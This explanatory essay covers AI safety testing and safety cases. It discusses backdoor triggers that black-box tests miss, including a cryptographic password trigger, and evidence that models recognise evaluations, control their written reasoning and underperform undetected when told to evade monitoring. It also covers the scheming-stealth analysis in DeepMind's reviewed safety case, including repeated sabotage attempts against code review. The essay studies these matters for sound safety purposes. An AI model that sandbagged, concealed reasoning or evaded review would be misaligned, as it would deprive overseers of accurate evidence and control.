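Srivastava asks how well black-box tests, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, can estimate a system's failure rate in use. He considers a system that misbehaves only under a hidden condition, called a trigger, which is rare in tests and common in use. Triggers need not involve deception. In one example, engineers test a self-driving car on data with hardly any snow, and somebody then buys the car in a place where it snows all the time.

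Let ε be the share of test inputs with the trigger, δ the share of inputs in use with it, *L* the difference in average harm between triggered and other inputs, and *m* the number of tests. For tests drawn at random from the test distribution, Srivastava proves that every method of estimating the harm in use has an average error of at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

for either the safe system or the unsafe one. Suppose that our coding assistant writes insecure code only when a project uses a new programming framework, which appears in one test task in 10,000 and in half of all real tasks. A thousand tests will miss the framework 90 per cent of the time. In that case, the results are the same for an assistant with a failure rate of zero and one with a failure rate of 50 per cent, and no statistical method can separate them. The formula gives a minimum error of 11 percentage points.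 A more direct argument doubles this: when the results are identical, the errors for the two assistants must add up to at least 50 points, so they average at least 25.

This bound applies only if the testers don't know about the framework. If they did, they could test it on purpose and reveal the problem with one well-chosen task. Srivastava also assumes that the unsafe system behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent.

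For testers who can choose each input in the light of earlier answers, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the inputs by a random rule, so that any input they try has the same probability ε of containing it. The average error in the worst case is then at least

(ε*L*/4) × (1 − *m*ε).

This is no cause for alarm, because the random rule also makes the trigger rare in use. When ε is one in 10,000, the bound is about 0.002 percentage points. A tester who always reported zero failures without running any tests would be off by only 0.01 percentage points on average.

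Srivastava uses cryptography to make the trigger common in use but very hard for even clever testers to find. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The system misbehaves only when the input contains a password made with the key, and every input in use contains one. Testers without the key would almost never find a valid password in any feasible number of attempts. The result depends on unproven but standard cryptographic assumptions, and it would fail if the testers could compute the function themselves. It also requires someone with the key to prepare the inputs in use, which fits deliberate sabotage better than an accident of training. Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical models have hidden triggers.

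Srivastava also calculates how many samples testers would need if they could use a probe, a tool that detects from the model's internals whether the trigger is active. The calculation is unreliable because it corrects for the probe's mistakes incorrectly. For example, if the trigger is active in 10 per cent of uses, always causes a failure and is the only cause of failure, the true failure rate is 10 per cent. With a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the trigger is active, Srivastava's estimate settles at about 1.2 per cent, and collecting more samples doesn't correct it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much data testers would need, although inspecting a model's internals can still reveal a condition that black-box tests miss.

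### Measuring evaluation awareness

How much the coding assistant's clean record reassures us depends largely on whether it can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, then asked each model up to five questions about whether a given transcript came from a test. They calculated how often each model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

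The measurement also depends on how researchers set it up. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to work well on one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Results also varied with which AI model had written the answers in a real-use transcript, and every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. GPT-5.4 almost never classified some transcripts of coding and office tasks as tests when asked about the motivation behind the tasks, but nearly always did when asked about their origin.

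Li and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. The real conversations also came from public sources, so they may differ from what a particular company's customers write.

An average score may be the wrong measure for a safety case. An assistant that waits for proof of real use needs to be certain about only a few tasks. If 1 per cent of real tasks were recognisably real and the rest were indistinguishable from tests, its score would be 0.505, barely better than guessing, yet the 1,000 tests would provide no evidence about whether it was misaligned. Evaluators would learn more by measuring the share of real tasks that a model can identify with near certainty.

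Researchers can also look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in what it says without being asked. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six open-weight models answered prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and between 93.9 and 99.8 per cent of each model's outputs showed no such awareness. Frontier models have shown far more in other tests. According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI had reported a rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent. These figures come from different models and perhaps different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

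Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, provide similar but less precise evidence. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.8, two of the company's measurements disagreed. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, the model expressed more awareness than its recent predecessors, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested less, and Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

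A model that says nothing about a test may still have recognised it. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose internal activity Anthropic also examined. In 6.5 per cent of turns, that activity suggested awareness that the model's text did not mention. The text expressed awareness in 1.1 per cent of turns, and another 9.4 per cent were unclear. Someone who read only the text would have missed most of the cases that the researchers detected.

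Reading a model's reasoning may also be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the models best able to control their reasoning among those the company has tested. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

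A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, goes further and suggests that GPT-6 Astra may have decided not to mention its awareness. Its evidence is that the model outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking benchmark with about a tenth as much text, so we should expect it to notice more and say less. That is a good reason not to assume a model is unaware just because it doesn't mention awareness, but it is not evidence that the model decided to conceal anything, since a model that writes less will mention everything less often. Another LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, is more careful. It argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness and relies too heavily on evaluators from the same model family, but that this shows only that some of the verdicts are overconfident, not that the model is unsafe.

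A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a test only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic judged that this awareness had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a report of an experiment on the earlier model Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness and repeated its behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, and other results changed little. One interpretation is that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, in which case the original tests made it look safer than it is. Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises a malicious request. If so, the suspicion would also protect real users, and suppressing it would have made the model look more dangerous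 than it is.

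## How a safety case states and challenges its assumptions

Anyone who certifies a system has to assume something about how an unsafe system would have behaved in the tests. In a safety case, the developer can write that assumption next to the step that needs it, where a reviewer can challenge it. Developers usually draw the argument in one of two notations, each with a different place for assumptions.

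### Two notations and a small argument

*Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE) has three main elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something people observed or measured, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several claims together support a more general one. A CAE diagram is a tree, with the most general claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

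*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) produces a similar tree but calls the claims "goals", the arguments "strategies" and the references to evidence "solutions". It is common in older industries. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

In an invented example of an inability argument, a company wants to show that a small model will not enable an amateur to break into a business's network. Its evidence is that the model failed all 40 practice tasks in a test. The table runs from the conclusion down to the evidence, and the letters mark the assumptions.

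| Claim | What we must assume to infer it from the row below |
|---|---|
| 1. The model will not enable an amateur to break into a business's network | **A.** The model could do so only by finding exploitable faults in the network's software |
| 2. The model cannot find such faults, whatever prompts and tools users give it | **B.** A model that could find them could also solve at least one of the 40 practice tasks |
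| 3. The model cannot solve any of the practice tasks, whatever prompts and tools users give it | **C.** The testers' prompts and tools were at least as good as the users' will be<br>**D.** The model did not fail on purpose<br>**E.** The company tested the same model that it will release |
| 4. The tested model solved none of the practice tasks | **F.** The scorer would have recognised a correct solution |
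| 5. Evidence: the log records 40 failures | |

Assumptions B to F are versions of the five assumptions behind almost any safety test. Assumption A is about how people break into networks, which no test of the model can confirm.

In GSN, the company could put these assumptions into three kinds of node, each attached to a goal or a strategy:

- A *context* node gives information that readers need to interpret the goal, such as "an amateur is someone with no training in computer security".
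- An *assumption* node states something that the argument relies on without supporting it, such as D.
- A *justification* node explains why a goal or strategy is reasonable, for example why the company chose these 40 tasks.

A reviewer has to read all three, because any of them can contain a premise that is easy to miss. The definition of an amateur, for example, excludes trained criminals from the argument, even though they can use the model too.

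In CAE, the developer puts the conditions on a step in a *side-claim*, also called a side-warrant, drawn beside the argument. Each of the assumptions A to F would be a side-claim or part of one. The developer can support a side-claim with evidence and arguments, or leave it unsupported and mark it as an assumption. In GSN, a developer has to turn an assumption node into a goal to add support. A side-claim is logically a premise like any other, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep it separate because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

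### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked for decades on assuring the software in reactors and aircraft, designed *Assurance 2.0* as a stricter way to write and review safety cases. Littlewood and Strigini give a system that has run for *n* hours without a failure an even chance of running for another *n*. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains how prior knowledge improves on this estimate. If we were already 95 per cent confident that the system had no critical faults, the same *n* hours would make it likely to run for another 10*n* without a critical failure. The safety case has to justify that prior confidence.

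Developers first separate reasoning from evidence. In a reasoning step, the premises must guarantee the conclusion. If they merely suggest it, Bloomfield and Rushby hold that either the step is a mistake or a premise is missing. For example, an engineer who argues that a system is safe because each known hazard is under control also needs a side-claim that there are no other hazards and that the known ones are not dangerous in combination. A developer who has not yet found the missing premise can add the side-claim "something missing here" as a reminder of the gap.

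Evidence can never guarantee a claim in this way, so people have to judge whether it is strong enough to treat the claim as true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend doing this in two stages, first stating the measurement and then what it means. The company needs C, D and E to get from the measurement, "The tested model solved none of the practice tasks," to the useful claim, "The model cannot solve any of them."

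Once the developer has written the argument in this form, software can check its logic by confirming that the tree is connected, that it has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or something else the method allows, such as a marked assumption. This formal check applies to every safety case, but it does not test whether the premises are true. A case whose only premise was the assumption that the system is safe would pass, so passing does not show that a system is safe.

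The second step is to use standard pieces of argument where they exist. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls these *theories* and gives the example of a theory of testing, under which we can trust a test if the scorer and procedure are right, the tested software is the actual software, and nothing else could spoil the test. Experts can examine such a theory once, and developers can then reuse it, but each developer still has to show that its conditions hold in their own case.

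Justifying an inference from past cases to new ones can be hard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of a published inability case about cyberattacks. One hypothetical step starts from the claim that no new type of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and concludes that no new type of attack carried out with AI will do so either. The side-claim refers to a theory that would justify this inference, which would have to explain why attacks with AI will resemble earlier ones. Cyberattacks may vary too much to support the inference, like the samples of wax in Norton's example, which can melt at different temperatures, whereas samples of bismuth all melt at the same one.

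### How much a passed test is worth

The third step is to weigh the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby advise comparing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is safe, and that a safe model would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If an unsafe model would pass 60 per cent of the time, then after a pass the chance that the model is safe is

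0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61 per cent.

If an unsafe model would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the same result gives

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95 per cent.

A *confirmation measure* expresses this difference as a single number. One popular measure, which John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not-C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not-C)],

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. It is near 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

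| Chance that an unsafe model passes | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% | Belief after a pass, starting from 90% | Confirmation measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 93% | 0.23 |
| 5% | 95% | 99% | 0.90 |

The column that starts from 90 per cent shows why final confidence is a poor measure of evidence. A developer who was already 90 per cent sure can run the weak test and truthfully report 93 per cent confidence, although the test added only three percentage points.

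Seven independent weak tests would together provide slightly more evidence than one strong test. But if an unsafe model recognises every test and always passes, while a safe model sometimes fails, a pass lowers the belief that the model is safe from 50 to 49 per cent.

Someone still has to supply the 60 per cent and the 5 per cent, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to exact figures. In one of their examples, the evidence that a scorer works is that engineers checked it thoroughly on the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed a little and the old checks do not cover the changes, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worth nothing. This seems slightly too harsh. If the scorer had failed on the old version, we would surely trust it less on the new one, so its success should count for something. But asking how a bad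 scorer would have done does reveal the problem.

### Defeaters and the doubts that remain

Next, people look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, all of which could affect the argument about the amateur:

- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself. For example, an amateur uses the model to break into a network.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when an engineer discovers that the scorer rejected correct solutions.
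- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The practice tasks might turn out to be harder than finding faults in real software.

The table also has a gap. Suppose that the model can solve just one of the practice tasks, and only on one attempt in 20. Testers who tried each task once would miss this 95 per cent of the time, even if A to F were all true. A reviewer who noticed this would have found an undercutting defeater. The company could respond by giving the model 100 attempts at each task. A model that solves a task on one attempt in 20 would fail all 100 attempts only 0.6 per cent of the time. The company would still have to add a side-claim that it is safe to ignore rarer successes.

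In Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can show that the defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept what is left as a *residual doubt*. Reviewers may also write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false.

Some engineers measure progress by the number of defeaters they have resolved, writing 9|10 for nine out of ten. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The count also does not show whether the unresolved defeater is trivial or fatal. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should only restore the confidence people had before anyone thought of it, or increase their confidence beyond that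 level.

Accepting a residual doubt means estimating how likely it is to matter and how much harm could follow. Barrett and colleagues found that this can be circular for frontier AI. Nobody can test a model for types of cyberattack that do not exist yet, so the published inability case relies on watching for new attacks after release. In Barrett and colleagues' version, the company promises to take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. One defeater is that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. To accept this as a residual doubt, the company has to estimate the risk from attacks that its monitoring might miss, but it relies on monitoring because it could not assess those attacks in advance.

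The shutdown claim also has a defeater. The company's evidence is a successful drill, and the side-claim is that the drill resembles a real emergency. But in a real emergency, managers would be under pressure to keep the product online. Barrett and colleagues suggest having an independent authority oversee the shutdown decision, which would change the system's operational context instead of adding evidence.

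The final goal of Assurance 2.0 is *indefeasible* confidence, which means that people have looked for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They need not be certain of the claim, and they may accept residual doubts after examining them. Bloomfield and Rushby also use this standard to decide when to stop work on a case.

Frontier AI developers probably can't meet this standard at present. Bloomfield and Rushby, who write mainly about traditional computer systems, say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how the system works. No developer understands a large language model that well. The company in the example could list every doubt its staff could think of, but it would have little basis for confidence that the list included every serious one.

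### Putting confidence into figures

A probability in a safety case can be part of the claim, as in "the chance of more than $1 billion of damage is at most 1 per cent per year", or it can express how strongly people believe the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the first when the goal is to establish a probability. Barrett and colleagues tried the second on the seven-day shutdown.

This small argument needs seven estimates. Three are for how well the evidence supports the claims about detection, revision and shutdown, and three are for the side-claims attached to that evidence. The seventh is for the side-claim that the company moves from one stage to the next without delay. Barrett and colleagues used invented values between 60 and 90 per cent and combined them in two ways:

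- The *product* method multiplies the seven values, which gives 17 per cent.
- The *sum of doubts* method adds up the seven shortfalls from 100 per cent and subtracts the total from 100 per cent. Here the shortfalls add up to 150 per cent, so confidence is zero.

They then calculated how high the seven values would have to be for 95 per cent confidence in the shutdown. With equal values *p*, the product method requires

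*p*<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.3 per cent,

and the sum of doubts method gives almost the same answer. A full safety case is much larger. With 100 elements at 99.3 per cent each, the product would be only about 50 per cent. Adding a premise that is less than certain always lowers the result, so a developer who writes out the assumptions carefully gets a worse score than one who leaves them out.

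Barrett and colleagues say that both methods assume the claims are independent. The product method does, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit however the claims are related.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people will rarely be able to justify values as high as 99.3 per cent, because many of them are judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product. They recommend using the figures to compare arguments, not as a measure of absolute confidence. For example, removing the doubt about detection would raise the result from 17 to 25 per cent, while removing the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20 per cent, so the company should work on detection first, all else being equal. They think it is more realistic for developers and regulators to aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks than for a trustworthy number.

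Many safety engineers are sceptical of numerical methods too. Barrett and colleagues report that Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low values and mostly ignore the structure of the argument. In their 2025 method, they consider why a claim has several supporting claims. If two of these address the same concern in different ways, confidence in the conclusion can be higher than confidence in either. This removes some of the pessimism from Barrett and colleagues' result, but the source of the numbers assigned at the bottom of the argument is still a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby still describe those numbers as subjective judgements.

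They think such numbers can help or mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, and a number would have been clearer. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk estimates that were far too low.

To make the judgements more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini play a panel of 50 experts with different roles. The panel estimated the chance that each of eight published doubts about the cyberattack case was justified. Its estimates ranged from 19 per cent for the doubt about scheming models to 73 per cent for a doubt about attackers' datasets. Ten runs gave similar estimates, but copies of one model probably share its mistakes, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right. The panel was better calibrated than the forecasting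 site Metaculus on 100 questions, but those questions had definite yes-or-no answers, and doubts about a safety case may never have them. Barrett and colleagues would still use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

### Whether templates bring universality back

If experts can examine an argument once and reuse it, they might be able to write one safety case for all AI systems and leave developers to fill in the details. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* comes closest to this. It classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases use, and offers *templates* (blueprints for a case) and *patterns* (smaller pieces of argument for recurring problems). One pattern is for updating a model after release, and another is for systems whose outputs nobody can check against an agreed right answer.

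In the second situation, people often argue that the new system is no riskier than what it replaces. The paper's case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. To make that argument here, someone has to find out how often the human evaluators make mistakes, whether the AI system makes different ones, and whether the old error rate was acceptable. *A Structured Approach* points out that the systems people use as a baseline often never had formal certification.

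As with Norton's rules of induction, the form of such an argument is universal, but the facts that make it convincing are not.

Templates could save a lot of work and make cases easier to compare, since most of these facts may need establishing only once. If an industry body had already examined a theory of testing and a list of hazards for tender systems, a developer might have only a few blanks to fill in. But the developer would still have to show that the theory and the list fit its own system. Somebody also has to decide which blanks the template contains, and a new kind of harm may need one that nobody has thought of. Even a correct answer can go out of date, since the supplier of the underlying model may change it without notice.

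Templates are still useful as a set of questions for every safety case. Including the question "Why would the model not fail these tests on purpose?" makes it harder for developers to forget that they are assuming it won't. Software can check that the developer has answered, but a person who knows the system has to judge whether the answer is good.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues think that people who write safety cases about AI alignment have borrowed the name and diagrams but left out most of the method. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their success in older industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails unless researchers also adopt the techniques used in those industries.

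One of their complaints is that the published cyberattack case examined by Barrett and colleagues gave evidence for the claim that the model posed no risk of new types of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. The seven-day shutdown comes from Barrett and colleagues' attempt to write that missing argument. Their version contained four side-claims that a reviewer could dispute, so the complaint seems justified.

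The larger complaint is that the work starts too late. In older industries, engineers first identify hazards and then try to remove each one. If they cannot, they reduce its likelihood or severity and record what they did, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues apply this process to a model that has learned too much about chemical and biological weapons from training data that is too large to clean completely. The developer can train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, and then train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The responsible person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users. Their own example, drawn in GSN, has separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

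*A Structured Approach* contains the partial reply that traditional engineers can trace an aircraft's behaviour back to its design, while AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A record of careful decisions is weaker evidence when nobody knows exactly how those decisions affected the model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries will be hard to apply to frontier AI. Their example also relies on published research rather than a real system's records, so it does not yet show how much such records would prove.

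Records from development can still support assumptions that tests cannot. The best example is assumption D, that the model did not fail on purpose. More tests of the same kind would not support it, but evidence that training never rewarded the model for hiding its abilities would. Only the people who trained the model can collect that evidence.

### Cases written to persuade

The developer that wants to release a system also writes the argument that it is safe. This invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret new evidence in its favour. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer that tests a model's hacking skills on tasks that are unlikely to reveal them. An honest developer could do this too, because it has to choose some tasks, and a set that makes the model look harmless may seem sensible.

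The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what everyone already believes. Feakins and colleagues take the term from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people on board. The inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who wrote it already assumed the Nimrod was safe.

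Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development. This answers his objection to safety cases when they are done properly, but it doesn't show that they will be in practice, since the Nimrod also came from an industry that knew how to write them.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and propose to balance them with opponents. They compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who is supposed to make the best case for one side because a prosecutor will argue the other. Under their proposal, the team first criticises its own argument, then colleagues who did not work on it look for defeaters, and finally outsiders do the same. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to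 the reviewers' mindset, since they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

One success does not show that the biases usually cancel out. In court, the prosecutor has legal powers to obtain evidence, and the judge works for neither side. An outside reviewer of an AI system usually sees only what the developer agrees to show, and often has less time and knowledge of the system than the developer. The developer may also choose the reviewer and make the final decision. Reviewers are more likely to correct the developer's bias if they can run their own tests and if someone other than the developer decides whether their objections succeed.

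Another proposal is to publish a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using both would fail. A risk case would at least make someone responsible for arguing that the safety case's assumptions are false.

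Confirmation measures help more modestly, by making developers ask how an unsafe system would have done on the same test. A biased developer can still give a convenient answer, but if the case states that "an unsafe model would pass this test only 5 per cent of the time", a reviewer can ask what that figure is based on. People outside Google DeepMind have had the chance to ask such questions about the company's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

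## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann et al., 2025) that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. An outside team reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., April 2026). Stephen Barrett had also led the work on the cyberattack case, and Robin Bloomfield is one of the two designers of Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied.

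Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Each first read the case alone to avoid groupthink, and then the team tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses, but they found important gaps in it as the basis for a deployment decision.

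### The argument

DeepMind's case had a forerunner. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, split the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

A developer can argue that the first factor is low because the system is unable to scheme. It can instead argue that the third is low, either because the system could not do serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it, or because control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues thought alignment science was too young for a safety case to rely on the second factor. They also wrote that nobody had yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind these arguments.

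DeepMind in effect set the middle factor to 1 by supposing that the model might be misaligned, and argued mainly about the first. As the reviewers describe it, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

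Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy and oversee them, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking out new facts.

DeepMind based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need similar skill to succeed. This makes the case less of an inability argument than its title suggests. Balesni and colleagues define inability as what a system cannot do even when no human tries to prevent it, but DeepMind's first premise assumes human oversight.

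The second premise requires only that the model lack at least one of the two abilities, so the case can still hold if DeepMind is wrong about one of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has enough stealth after all, and a 10 per cent chance that it has enough situational awareness. If these chances are independent, the chance that it has both is only 1 per cent. But DeepMind tested both abilities in the same general way, by giving the model tasks and watching it fail. A model that recognised the tests and failed on purpose could make both findings wrong, and the chance that it has both abilities could then be close to 10 per cent.

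The reviewers also doubted that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. A stealthy model without situational awareness might learn everything it needed from its prompt, and a situationally aware model without stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind argue instead that the model lacks both abilities, which would be much harder to show. If either ability were enough for severe harm, the same independent 10 per cent chances that the model has each ability would give a 19 per cent chance that it was dangerous.

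### What the case left unstated

The main claim concerned "AI model X in deployment Y", and the reviewers found that DeepMind had not specified the model and deployment precisely enough for anyone to check the claim.

The safety case did not define severe harm. In a separate paper, DeepMind researchers had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and said that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. DeepMind is right that a company should not decide alone how much harm society will tolerate, but a safety case still needs a figure, because the amount of harm determines whether a model would need stealth to cause it.

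The system's boundary was also unclear. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a realistic deployment with 11 components, including the language model, its memory and tools, access rules, monitors, logs, and the people who assign and approve its work. They said DeepMind had tested only the language model. In use, the memory might accumulate facts about the company, and the software that links the model's actions might combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. Either could give the whole system an ability that the model lacked in the tests.

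DeepMind limited the safety case to "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within DeepMind or throughout Google. Google has about 185,000 employees, and its Chrome browser and Android operating system each have billions of users. The reviewers did not know which teams would use the model, for what, or who would check its work, so they could not judge how much damage a mistake in the argument might allow.

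The case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, but DeepMind gave no measurable condition that would invalidate it sooner. The case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which AI developers work hard to improve. Agents are more useful when they understand their situation and when they can plan creatively, an ability that is part of stealth. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in advance what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

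The reviewers could not establish what the safety case was for. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, which suggests that it played some part in the release, but DeepMind's safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The case had no register of hazards or numerical limit on risk, which is a serious omission if DeepMind relied on it to deploy the model but an unfair criticism if it was only research. The reviewers applied the stricter standard, for deployment, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing unique to DeepMind.

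### Whether accidents refute a premise about scheming

The comparison with employees depends on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", though the paper elsewhere makes an exception for the most skilled. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this claim. The reviewers looked for the examples and found only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had worked so far.

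They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, no one needed to hide the harmful change, because it passed the ordinary controls when people took it for a normal one.

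Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage meets the threshold if the estimate is roughly right, and one example is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could reply that it meant only deliberate, covert harm, but its one reported clarification weakens that reply. Before the review, Mary Phuong explained the intended headline claim, and the reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate. DeepMind had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

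The counter-examples weaken the narrower premise that a *scheming* model would need exceptional stealth, but they don't refute it. An accident shows that a harmful change can get past the controls, and a saboteur who submitted the same change would not need to hide it any better. But the saboteur would have to find a change that the controls would miss, while CrowdStrike's engineers made one by chance. Mistakes that cause disasters are also rare, and we hardly ever hear about the many that somebody caught.

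Much then depends on what happens when a reviewer catches a harmful change. Suppose that code review catches 99 per cent of them and that each attempt is independent. If reviewers treat every catch as an honest mistake, a model that tries 500 times will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3 per cent.

If the company recognises the first attempt it catches as sabotage and shuts the model down, the model succeeds only if its first attempt goes undetected, which has a probability of 1 per cent. In the first situation, the model can succeed by trying repeatedly, even if it is often caught. DeepMind listed related concerns that AI agents may act faster than people can respond, have more opportunities to do harm than employees do, and face weaker oversight because strict oversight is expensive. It still expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The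 reviewers object that it neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

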